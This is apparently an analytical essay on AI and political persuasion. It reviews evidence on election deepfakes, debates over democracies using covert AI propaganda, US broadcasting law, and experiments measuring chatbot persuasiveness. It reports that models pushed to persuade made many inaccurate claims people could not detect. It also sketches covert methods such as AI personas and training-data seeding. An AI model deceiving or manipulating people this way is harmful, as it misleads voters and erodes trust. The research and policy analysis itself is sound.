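Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, checked this argument against the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For the other 39, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, such as by hiring a voice actor or video editor, and it was never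 more than a few hundred dollars.

Some of the most effective fakes need almost no technology. Someone made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" out of a real speech. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content in the election misinformation it recorded. Kapoor and Narayanan think crude fakes work because their audience already agrees with the message and doesn't look closely, and that people who disagree will reject even a perfect forgery.

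The count includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it would miss a forgery that fooled everyone. Simon and Altay answer that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left other traces, such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. They don't rule out subtler effects.

The figures are also two years old, and The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a very different situation. This doesn't refute the sceptics' argument, since they say that extra fakes compete for the same readers. Evidence that the new deepfakes had changed many people's opinions would seriously weaken it.

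*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. Influencers and political consultants tend to use AI openly, or to promote their own side, because a hidden attack could get them sued or ruin their reputation. If so, we can infer little from the low count about foreign intelligence services, which have much less to fear from lawsuits or a bad reputation.

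The point about production costs would still hold with superintelligence, because content is already cheap to produce and making it cheaper changes little, however good the AI is. People's attention would also still be limited, but an assistant they consult every day already has it. Freear (2025) notes in *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that chatbots already have hundreds of millions of weekly users.

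In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier gave only a footnote to chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, and treated the idea as pure speculation. Two years later Simon and Altay devoted a section to human–AI relationships. They point out that no AI company has offered politicians a way to reach voters through its chatbot's answers, and that many countries would restrict this by law. They add that no hostile state is known to have taken over a major platform's recommendation system. They concede that a company might slant its own chatbot to please a government or for its own political reasons. They expect the public to notice all but the subtlest attempts, though this is less reassuring if the chatbot is a superintelligence.

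### Rivals persuade too

Anyone who uses AI to persuade the public will usually face others doing the same. Journalists can use it to make accurate news clearer and more appealing, and Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that they start with an enormous advantage because people read far more reliable news than misinformation. For AI to favour misinformation overall, they argue, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. If someone reads 50 reliable articles for every false one, for example, a 1 per cent increase in their reading of reliable news adds as many articles as a 50 per cent increase in their reading of misinformation.

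In their later paper, Simon and Altay accept that AI probably helps producers of misinformation more than it helps newsrooms, which have reputations to protect and less need to cut costs. They still doubt that polished fakes persuade many more people than crude ones. However, the calculation measures how much people read and leaves out the consequences, and one well-timed false story about a troop movement could matter more than a year of ordinary misinformation.

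Kalla and Broockman found that campaign messages had no effect on average, but they reject the explanation that rival campaigns cancelled each other out. They compared voters who had received a message with similar voters who hadn't. The opposing campaign didn't know who was in which group, so it couldn't have aimed its replies at the voters who had received the message. Competition does play a part in Kalla and Broockman's theory, because people who have heard both sides are harder to persuade. Early messages sometimes worked for a while because the other side had hardly begun campaigning.

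This gives governments that can silence their opponents a large advantage. An autocrat who controls the news can make sure citizens hear only one side for years, much as American voters do in the early months of a campaign. Simon and Altay limit their argument to democracies and urge caution about other systems, though they expect censorship, surveillance and violence to matter more than AI there.

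The argument that rival campaigns cancel out doesn't depend on AI staying near its present level, as the evidence from past campaigns does. Two equally persuasive superintelligences arguing for opposite sides might leave public opinion roughly where it started, but not if one group had exclusive access to superintelligence, as Forethought fears. Both would also have to reach the same people, and a rival can't answer an argument that a personal AI assistant makes in a private conversation.

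### "Cognitive warfare" and the cost of alarm

If persuasion is this hard, Western governments may already be overestimating foreign propaganda. Some of their advisers speak of "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to change how a whole population thinks and behaves to destabilise its institutions. In *AI in the age of distrust*, Lahmann (2024), a legal scholar at Leiden University, argues that this idea assumes a simple link between message and behaviour. He accepts that Russia and China try to influence Western publics, but says researchers have very little evidence that these efforts change what people do. Many of the most harmful false stories start at home, and foreign operators only amplify them. Calling the problem an attack from abroad draws attention away from the domestic quarrels that make people receptive.

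Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to be involved in electoral fraud. The pro-Russian side won, and some people called it the first election swung by a deepfake, though nobody knows how many votes the recording changed. Simon and Altay quote two researchers who think this explanation leaves out the pro-Russian feeling and distrust of institutions that Slovaks already had.

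Lahmann worries most about what governments will do in response. In 2021, *NATO Review*, the alliance's magazine, published a proposal for an AI system that would monitor social networks and online media for hostile campaigns and alert officials. The system would have to process the personal data of huge numbers of ordinary users. Its alerts would put officials under pressure to delete posts, including those of citizens who sincerely held the opinion the foreign operator was promoting. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several authoritarian-minded governments used the fear of health disinformation as an excuse to suppress speech.

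Fear of manipulation can also damage trust directly. People tend to think that others are more gullible than they are, so a voter who sees through a deepfake may still conclude that it fooled everyone else and that the election result is meaningless. An operation that persuades nobody could do harm this way if newspapers report it as a success. Simon and Altay cite an American study in which four in five people worried about AI misinformation in the 2024 presidential election. Those who followed more news about AI worried more, though this may be because worried people seek out such news. In another study they cite, alarming coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in printed news.

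Simon and Altay acknowledge that the warnings before 2024 may have done some good, and that underreacting to AI could do more harm than overreacting. Lahmann's forecast that language models would change little rests partly on Simon, Altay and Mercier's 2023 article, so it depends on AI persuading people no better than older methods did. His objection to censorship would hold even if a superintelligence could change minds at will. The threat would then no longer be exaggerated, but the government would still be monitoring everyone's speech to find foreign manipulation, and it might also own the most persuasive AI in the country.

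## Two views on whether democracies should use AI propaganda against rivals

Lahmann worries about what democracies do to their own citizens in the name of defence. A government could also respond to foreign manipulation by running its own operations against the publics and officials of rival states. Some AI company leaders and military officers think democracies must do something like this, because otherwise a rival with better tools would gain a dangerous lead. The opposing view is that states should give up all covert manipulation and address foreign publics only in their own name.

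Hardly anyone on either side defends a democracy using AI propaganda on its own voters. The two sides disagree about whether foreigners deserve the same protection, and whether a government that manipulates foreigners can keep the same tools from being used at home.

### Amodei's rule

Amodei states the first view as a rule that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He fears that powerful AI could make autocracy permanent, and he sees no way to prevent this except to arm democracies. He wants the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead to defend themselves and to limit what autocracies do with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI models now matter strategically to whole nations, and compared a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to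 Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

In his January essay, Amodei applied the rule to four tools: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He would let democracies use the weapons and the advice, but only under close scrutiny, because he fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He calls "domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda" entirely illegitimate and draws a bright red line against both.

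Abroad, he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He doesn't explain how, and he never explicitly approves of propaganda aimed at foreigners. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* interprets the rule as permitting such propaganda. The article also reports that he wants democracies to "win the information war" and to provide channels of information that autocracies can't block.

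Their reading is plausible, since it is hard to weaken a government from inside without changing what people there believe. But intelligence services could also weaken one by hacking, recruiting officials or helping dissidents communicate. Amodei adds that mass propaganda with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. He seems to mean propaganda that helps trap people under a totalitarian state, but a democracy that ran mass propaganda abroad would still have to explain why its campaign was different.

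Much depends on which feature of autocracies a democracy is supposed to avoid copying. If the feature is control over their own citizens, a democracy can deceive a rival's public without copying it. But if the feature is manipulating people who can't hold the government to account, deceiving foreigners does copy it, because they can't vote the government out.

The ban on propaganda at home also needs to be backed by law. In June Amodei proposed four safeguards for civil liberties in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, none of which covers propaganda. He would put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures, ban their use at home, stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk, and give people facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. He also wants a coalition of democracies whose members would have to reject AI-powered repression, but that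 condition, too, concerns what governments do to their own people.

### The military case for matching rivals

Military officers who favour these tools tend to worry about falling behind. Before the 2024 election, Austin Coombs, a US Army psychological operations officer, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Russia was using AI to make its fake accounts more convincing and to adapt its messages as the public reacted. He thought China wanted to deter the United States from intervening in future conflicts, or to polarise Americans. He argued that if the United States didn't respond, it would become less able to influence and stabilise other regions.

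Coombs also hopes AI will relieve a staff shortage. Regional military commands, special operations commands and embassies all ask for psychological operations teams, which have to split into small units to cover large areas. AI could help a small team write messages faster, simulate how an audience would react to several versions and warn commanders of the risks. US Special Operations Command has also asked companies for AI propaganda tools. Coombs wants clear rules on acceptable uses, since current policies are often too vague to guide soldiers, but he leaves open whether messages should be true or carry the army's name.

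In *Soft Power 'Sky Net'* (2023), an article for the *Australian Army Journal*, infantry officer Callum Muntz makes the case for a middle-sized country using AI propaganda. He accepts that Australia can't match larger powers in military strength or outpace its competitors in information technology. He thinks it should aim "not to lose", which means keeping up in the contest for influence, especially over unaligned countries in the region.

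He illustrates the danger with an imagined Chinese campaign in 2025. Chinese military AI alters intercepted radio traffic so that coalition commanders seem to order the killing of prisoners. Callers posing as US officials tell soldiers' families that the soldiers are under investigation for war crimes. Chinese troops then land in Taiwan in Singaporean uniforms, and a fake video shows Singapore's prime minister saying that the country's armed forces have gone rogue. The confusion gives the invaders about 12 hours.

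Muntz's scenario supports defence more than attack. Secure radios and a quick way to authenticate a video would have helped the coalition more than a propaganda campaign inside China. Muntz replies that attackers always hold the initiative, because they can study a defence and then get round it. The offensive tool he describes would divide a population by ethnicity, culture, gender or politics, whereas the German bombing of British cities united people, partly because Germany couldn't see how they were reacting. But setting Chinese citizens against one another would not prove that a recording from Manila was fake. It would protect Australia only if the threat deterred Beijing or the division weakened China's ability to fight, and the scenario is not evidence for either.

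Colonel RC Smith, in a commentary published with the article, wants the Australian Army to take the opportunity but does not think success is certain. He points out that Russia has kept broad public support for its war in Ukraine partly by limiting access to social media. An operation run from a closed country can reach people in an open society fairly easily, but the reverse is much harder. Democracies would therefore have less influence even with equally good tools, unless AI could get past the censors, as Amodei hopes.

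Muntz does not examine the ethics himself, but says somebody must do so before anyone takes his ideas further. He asks readers to imagine AI campaigns aimed at a country's teenagers. Setting ethics aside, he notes that digital marketing already influences teenagers, and finds it difficult to see why governments could not "play the same game".

### The case for renunciation

Many people object when marketers manipulate children, so the comparison with marketing does little to justify government propaganda. The objection is that manipulation bypasses a person's judgement. People can ask what a government wants when it makes an argument openly, but they don't know to ask when an AI posing as a neighbour makes the same argument, whether it works for Moscow or Washington. Manipulating people who live under an autocrat is no fairer, since they had little say in what their government did.

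Democracies have used such methods before. *Apple Pie Propaganda?* (Sager 2015), a law review article about American government broadcasting, quotes Elmer Davis, who ran the US propaganda office during the Second World War. Davis thought entertainment films were the easiest way to plant an idea, because viewers "do not realize that they are being propagandized".

Defenders of covert operations can reply that states do much worse things to one another. If an army may bomb a barracks, it seems odd to forbid it from misleading the soldiers inside. Supporters of renunciation could accept this and still reject most influence operations, because these usually target civilians in peacetime, as with Muntz's tool for dividing a population.

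A true message with a false sender is a harder case. A citizen of a censored country might dismiss an accurate report about a war if it came from the enemy, or risk arrest for sharing it. Hiding the source could help that person reach a true belief. A strict rule against covert manipulation would forbid this. A looser rule would allow hidden senders as long as the content was true, but the operators would judge the truth of their own messages in secret.

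Covert manipulation may also damage a democracy's credibility. In Muntz's scenario, the United States promptly denounces the reports of war crimes as fake, but many people still have doubts after the facts come out. They would doubt the government more if it had spread fake reports itself. Mercier's work suggests why, since people judge a message partly by whether they think the speaker means well. Democracies have more to lose than autocracies because they can't order newspapers, voters or allies to accept their version of events.

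This harm depends on somebody finding out, as reporters did with a secret American campaign against a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines. A superintelligence might make fewer mistakes than human operators, but a rival's superintelligence would be better than people at finding them. Even without proof of a campaign, people who knew that a government had a superhuman persuader might reasonably distrust everything the government told them, including the truth. A promise not to use the persuader would help only if outsiders could check that it was kept, and proposed treaties face the same difficulty.

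The last worry is that governments will use the tools on their own citizens. Sager describes the Office of War Information, which President Roosevelt created in 1942. It ran Voice of America broadcasts abroad, tried to demoralise enemy troops, and worked with Hollywood on films that built support for the war at home. According to the Cold War Radio Museum, many members of Congress still had the office's domestic propaganda in mind when they debated peacetime broadcasting in 1947. The office shows that one organisation can easily produce propaganda for both foreign and domestic audiences, though it was never supposed to work only abroad.

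Amodei shares the worry and compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. Democracies normally have safeguards against using their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but he thinks a government could bypass these safeguards because AI tools need few people to operate. He also says the safeguards are already weakening in some democracies.

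AI also removes a practical obstacle to turning foreign propaganda methods on a government's own citizens. A team that knows how to persuade people in Russian may be of little use against voters in Ohio, but a model that has learned to persuade Russians could probably be used on those voters the same day. It would still have to learn what Ohioans care about, but a government has plenty of information about its own citizens.

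### Open broadcasting as an alternative

A state that renounces manipulation can still broadcast accurate news under its own name, as the United States does through Voice of America. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy* (2012) also lists libraries, exhibitions, concerts and educational exchanges among the ways American diplomats try to reach foreign publics. The declassified intelligence on Ukraine is a more recent case of a government trying to persuade people in its own name.

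A state can also help people get past censorship. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, describes a strategy of using AI to defeat the censors so that better-informed Chinese citizens can bring about democratic reform themselves. Both views can support this, because it serves Amodei's aim of weakening autocracies from inside and leaves people to make up their own minds.

An autocrat would probably not care about the difference between open broadcasting and covert propaganda. A government that depends on censorship may fear an open internet more than fake accounts, so it could treat uncensored news as an attack and retaliate. Open broadcasting isn't neutral either, since the broadcaster chooses which true stories to tell. An AI that could get accurate news past every censor could also deliver disguised messages, and a censored public would have to trust the sender not to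 do so.

Supporters of covert operations can also say that open methods are too slow and reach only people who are willing to listen. These are real disadvantages for a state that renounces manipulation while its rivals do not. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay criticising Amodei, rejects great-power competition itself. It argues that such competition becomes reckless if AI is as dangerous as its makers believe, and that only international cooperation can make the technology serve humanity.

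### The Smith-Mundt Act

American law on Voice of America has long been meant to let the government influence foreigners but not its own citizens. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised the State Department to spread information about the United States abroad. Representative Karl Mundt wanted it to counter Soviet propaganda. The original act did not explicitly ban distributing the material at home, and members of Congress and journalists could examine it at the State Department. In practice, though, the material was distributed only abroad, which Sager calls a de facto ban.

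Fear of government propaganda was only one reason for the limit. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, it was meant to reassure private American broadcasters, who might have struggled to compete with a well-funded government station. Sager adds that some representatives opposed the bill because they distrusted "leftists" in the State Department.

In 1972 Congress explicitly banned the agency from distributing its material within the United States. According to MountainRunner's *Background on the Smith-Mundt “Firewall”*, a blog post on the law's history, Senator Buckley wanted to show a government film on his programme for constituents. Senator Fulbright objected, but the Attorney General thought the act let the agency provide material on request. Fulbright then persuaded Congress to pass the ban. In 1985 the Zorinsky Amendment also barred the agency from spending its funds "to influence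 public opinion in the United States".

Many ethnic broadcasters in the United States used the programmes despite the ban. BBG Watch, a website that follows American government broadcasting, quotes an official blog saying that they did so even though the agency officially refused requests from broadcasters such as Sudanese ones in Minnesota and Cuban ones in Miami.

By 2012 the internet had made the ban look outdated. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of a change told Congress that officials held back from legitimate communication with foreigners for fear of breaking the law. They also argued that Americans should be able to see what their government was broadcasting abroad. Critics feared that the government would become bolder about persuading Americans, or that the broadcasters would lose interest in foreign audiences.

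Congress amended the act as part of the defence authorisation bill for 2013. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the State Department and the broadcasting agency may now make their programmes available to Americans on request, and they may use any medium even if Americans are likely to see the result. But they still may not use the funds to influence American public opinion.

The amendment covers only the State Department and the broadcasting agency, as Sager points out, although some early press reports said it would let the Pentagon propagandise Americans. The old ban didn't cover other agencies either, so the Smith-Mundt Act has never restrained the military or the intelligence services, which are the most likely to run covert AI operations. Other laws do restrain them, including one that forbids covert action intended to influence American politics or public opinion. Whether an operation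 breaks that law again depends on what the operator intended.

The US Agency for Global Media, which now oversees Voice of America, has turned this test into instructions for its staff (USAGM, 2019). Staff may publish online even though Americans can read the material. If they pay Facebook to promote a post, they must first exclude the United States from its audience. Apps in the American app store must keep news alerts off unless the user asks for them. If a platform offers no way to avoid pushing content to Americans, staff may not use it until the agency has reviewed it.

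Some Republicans want the old ban back. Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to restore it in September 2025, arguing that Americans could work out the truth without the government telling them what to believe, according to his office's *Lee Introduces Charlie Kirk Act To Ban Government Funded Propaganda* (2025). The Fulcrum, a news site, reports that Representative Thomas Massie introduced a bill with the same aim a few weeks later. But the agencies already may not target Americans, so restoring the ban would mainly keep Americans from seeing broadcasts that their government makes in their name. It would not affect covert military operations.

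Sager proposes instead that whatever the two agencies distribute within the United States should clearly identify the government as its source. He thinks this would be easier to enforce than a ban on distribution, and he worries that the 2013 change lets the agencies spread material anonymously. Congress considered a similar requirement in the Truth in Broadcasting Act of 2005, which failed. If a government labelled everything it published, in every country, it would matter much less who came across it. But that would rule out covert operations, so anyone who thinks democracies need them would have to reject it.

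### Can the line hold online?

The test of intention works fairly well for open broadcasting, because an American who comes across a Voice of America article can see who published it. It protects people much less from covert operations. If an AI poses as a Brazilian student on a public forum, Americans can read its posts too, and journalists may quote them. The operator can then deceive Americans while truthfully saying that it never targeted them.

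A government that wanted to keep its propaganda away from Americans could do so more easily with private chatbot conversations than with public posts. A chatbot can ask people where they live and stop if they say the United States, which a radio station can't do. The separation would be imperfect, because some people would lie or hide their location, and those the chatbot persuaded would talk to friends and relatives in America.

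Training-data seeding is the hardest method to contain. Developers collect text from all over the web, so material that an American agency published to influence foreign chatbots could also shape the answers of American ones. The agency would have no setting to exclude the United States. If the military had to follow USAGM's rule about platforms that can't exclude Americans, it would need a special review to use this method.

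A superintelligence would also make a test of intention easier to evade. It might predict that a false story planted in Brazil would reach American voters a week before an election. A president who wanted that result could approve the operation and say it was aimed at Brazilians. Congress could instead forbid operations that the planners expect, or their AI predicts, will substantially affect Americans. Investigators might even find this rule easier to enforce, because they could check the AI's predictions if a written record of them survives.

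### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of the dispute is about facts. Evidence could show how much covert AI persuasion achieves, whether targeting a rival's public with propaganda makes the rival stop its own, how often operations are exposed, and how often governments use the tools on their own citizens. If matching a rival's propaganda did not change the rival's behavior, much of the military case would fail, although a state might still want the tools for use in a war.

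The first of these facts would not settle the matter by itself. If AI persuades people only slightly, as Simon and Altay expect, then Coombs and Muntz overestimate the danger of doing nothing, and democracies would lose little by renouncing these tools. But covert campaigns would also do less harm, apart from the damage to trust. If AI becomes a superhuman persuader, a rival that alone has it becomes far more dangerous, and so does a democratic government that has it. Amodei wants to arm democracies but also fears what they might do with the weapons, and better AI would strengthen both views.

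Other disagreements are about values, above all whether a government owes foreigners the same respect for their judgement that it owes its citizens. A covert campaign might help to bring down a dictator, stay secret and have no effect at home. Someone who thinks manipulation wrongs the person manipulated would still object to it, but Amodei's rule would give little basis for objecting, because it concerns only what a practice does to the democracy that uses it.

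People also differ over how much risk to accept. Someone who thinks permanent autocracy is the worst possible outcome might accept some danger to democracy at home to prevent it. Someone who thinks democracies are more likely to fail from within would not accept that danger, even if the two agreed on how likely permanent autocracy is.

A compromise would allow covert manipulation against enemy forces in wartime and forbid it otherwise. But this would not satisfy Coombs or Muntz, who want to use these tools before any war starts. Muntz thinks cooperation, competition and conflict can overlap, so a government that wanted to use the tools could claim the conflict had already begun.

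## How far AI changes people's minds, and for how long

People disagree about whether democracies should match their rivals' AI propaganda or renounce it, partly because they disagree about how well AI persuades. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning some people to talk with an AI that argues a case and others to have a neutral chat. They can rarely run such an experiment on a covert campaign, so nearly all the evidence comes from people who agreed to take part in a study.

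In most of these experiments, participants rate how much they agree with a political statement, often from 0 to 100, and rate it again after an AI has argued for it in a typed conversation. The effect is the difference in points between their average final rating and the control group's. A ten-point effect may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, and many of those who moved may still be on the same side as before.

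### AI against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, published in June 2026 and later updated, reports four experiments that compared AI with people chosen for their skill at persuasion. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants and specified their main analyses in advance. In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten statements about British policy, then talked with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was human.

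| Persuaders | Gain over the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI itself raised agreement by about 12.9 points.

The researchers gave the humans a good chance. The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the ten statements they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a £1,000 prize and bonuses for each conversation. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour.

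Some people might have matched the AI even though the average person did not, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The most persuasive human, a debater, shifted opinions by 9.9 points, four points less than the AI. Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

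The AI's lead was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). This modest difference fits the suggestion that voters would be easier to persuade on foreign policy, which many seldom think about, than on party politics.

### Coaching the humans and slowing down the AI

Chess and Go players have improved by studying the programs that beat them. To see whether persuaders could do the same, the researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. But their effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.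 Measured against the AI in the same experiment, the gap narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments.)

A debater typically wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers then made the AI write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

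Word for word, these models were no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater, and their advantage came from how much they could write. This counts against the idea that AI will win by finding hidden weaknesses in the human mind. The finding gives little protection in practice, since no propagandist would slow an AI down, but it does suggest that human campaigners could narrow the gap by preparing text in advance. The experiment prevented this by disabling copy and paste, so the AI's lead over a well-organised human team may be smaller than the experiment found.

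### Why facts matter more than tailoring

Writing more seems to persuade people mainly by including more facts. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Humans who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive.

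Earlier experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had similar results. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from people in Britain, who talked to 19 models about 707 political issues, and gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Telling a model just to be as persuasive as it could raised agreement by 8.3 points, and telling it to supply facts and evidence raised agreement by 10.6 points. Storytelling and other techniques that psychologists recommend did less well than facts, and a few did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive. On average, each extra claim a model made was associated with a further 0.3 points of agreement.

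Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, as well as training models on details such as age, gender and party. Together these methods added 0.4 points, and no single method added more than one point. In earlier work, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its general ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) got the same result, and also found no clear gain from letting people converse with the model. In the much larger experiments of 2025, however, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

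Nobody yet knows why the number of claims matters so much. The 2026 researchers suggest that each claim might add a little, that a long list is more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the second explanation is right, a long list can substitute for tailoring, because a persuader who can offer 37 reasons has less need to know in advance which one will work. A conversation also provides some tailoring without extra effort, because people say what bothers them and the model replies to it.

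These experiments do not test the kind of agent Amodei imagines, which has known someone for months or years. A dozen facts from a questionnaire reveal much less about a person than a record of their private conversations. The experiments are better evidence about the targeting a foreign operator could do with data bought from advertisers.

There is also some evidence against the importance of facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to supply facts. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20 percentage points to 11. They also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views, while urging them to act, such as by calling their representative,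 was associated with larger changes. But the models chose these strategies themselves, and they may have urged action mostly when someone was already being persuaded. Facts are the best-supported explanation of what changes opinions, but not every model persuades best by listing them.

### Why accuracy can fall as persuasiveness rises

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, AI tended to be less accurate when it was more persuasive. They checked 466,769 claims using an AI with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate. On these figures, people heard about twice as many accurate claims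 when the model was told to use facts, but at least four times as many inaccurate ones.

The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A more likely explanation for the errors is that a model pushed to give more and more facts runs out of the ones it knows well and adds doubtful ones. Training can have the same effect, because rewarding a model for changing minds does not reward it for being right.

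If so, a developer could avoid some of the loss in accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training open models to persuade. Rewarding the replies that a second model predicted would work best made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Training them to imitate successful conversations made them noticeably more accurate, but no more persuasive.

An operator who doesn't care about the truth has little reason to keep its claims accurate, because participants in the 2026 experiments could rarely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people felt they had learned as much from the false ones. Mercier argues that people check what they hear against what they already know, but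 this offered little protection here, because participants usually knew too little about the subject to check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

AI can also make more errors when it argues for one side than for the other. Rand and colleagues ran experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with an AI that argued for one of the leading candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for right-wing candidates in all three countries, although the researchers had told it to stick to facts. A government that used such a model would spread errors it had not chosen and might not notice.

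### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Advertisements are a useful comparison because campaigns use them. Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models. They measured the share of people who supported a policy afterwards, not support on a 100-point scale. When chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state college fees, support rose by 20.3 percentage points over a control group. A real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved 13.6 per cent of people and an advertisement moved about 5.9 per cent, but this comparison is weaker because the advertisement failed to play and the researchers had to adjust a figure from an earlier experiment.

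In the earlier experiment, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two older Claude models were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements or a three-minute video of a teacher. Newer models probably explain part of the change, but the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words in a typical conversation, which may have mattered as much.

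In the comparison, one chatbot conversation was more persuasive than a single short advertisement, but a campaign could show the same person several advertisements in the time the conversation takes.

Both experiments were about policies. For candidates, Rand and colleagues found that the AI slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported its candidate and had a larger effect on people who opposed that candidate. Talking about policy worked better than talking about personality. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and still moved towards its candidate, whereas Kalla and Broockman found that canvassers had almost no effect on vote choice in the months before American general elections. But the two results are hard to compare, because Kalla and Broockman questioned voters days or weeks after a visit, and most AI experiments measure the effect within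 minutes.

### From opinions to actions

A government that wants to weaken an alliance may need people to march, donate or complain to their representatives, and people who express an opinion in a survey won't necessarily do any of this. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which models tried to persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to go to the petition's page and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

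The researchers found no correlation between how much a strategy changed opinions and how much it increased signing, though eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate one. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue worked well on opinions but increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight. A mixture of all the strategies, from which the model could choose as it went along, increased signing the most, by 23.7 points.

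The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. A state that only rouses existing supporters can therefore still fill a street with protesters or a politician's inbox with messages, and opinion polls would barely change.

In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI used concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. These sums are small, and signing a petition takes little effort, so neither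 result shows that AI could persuade people to make a large sacrifice, such as refusing military service.

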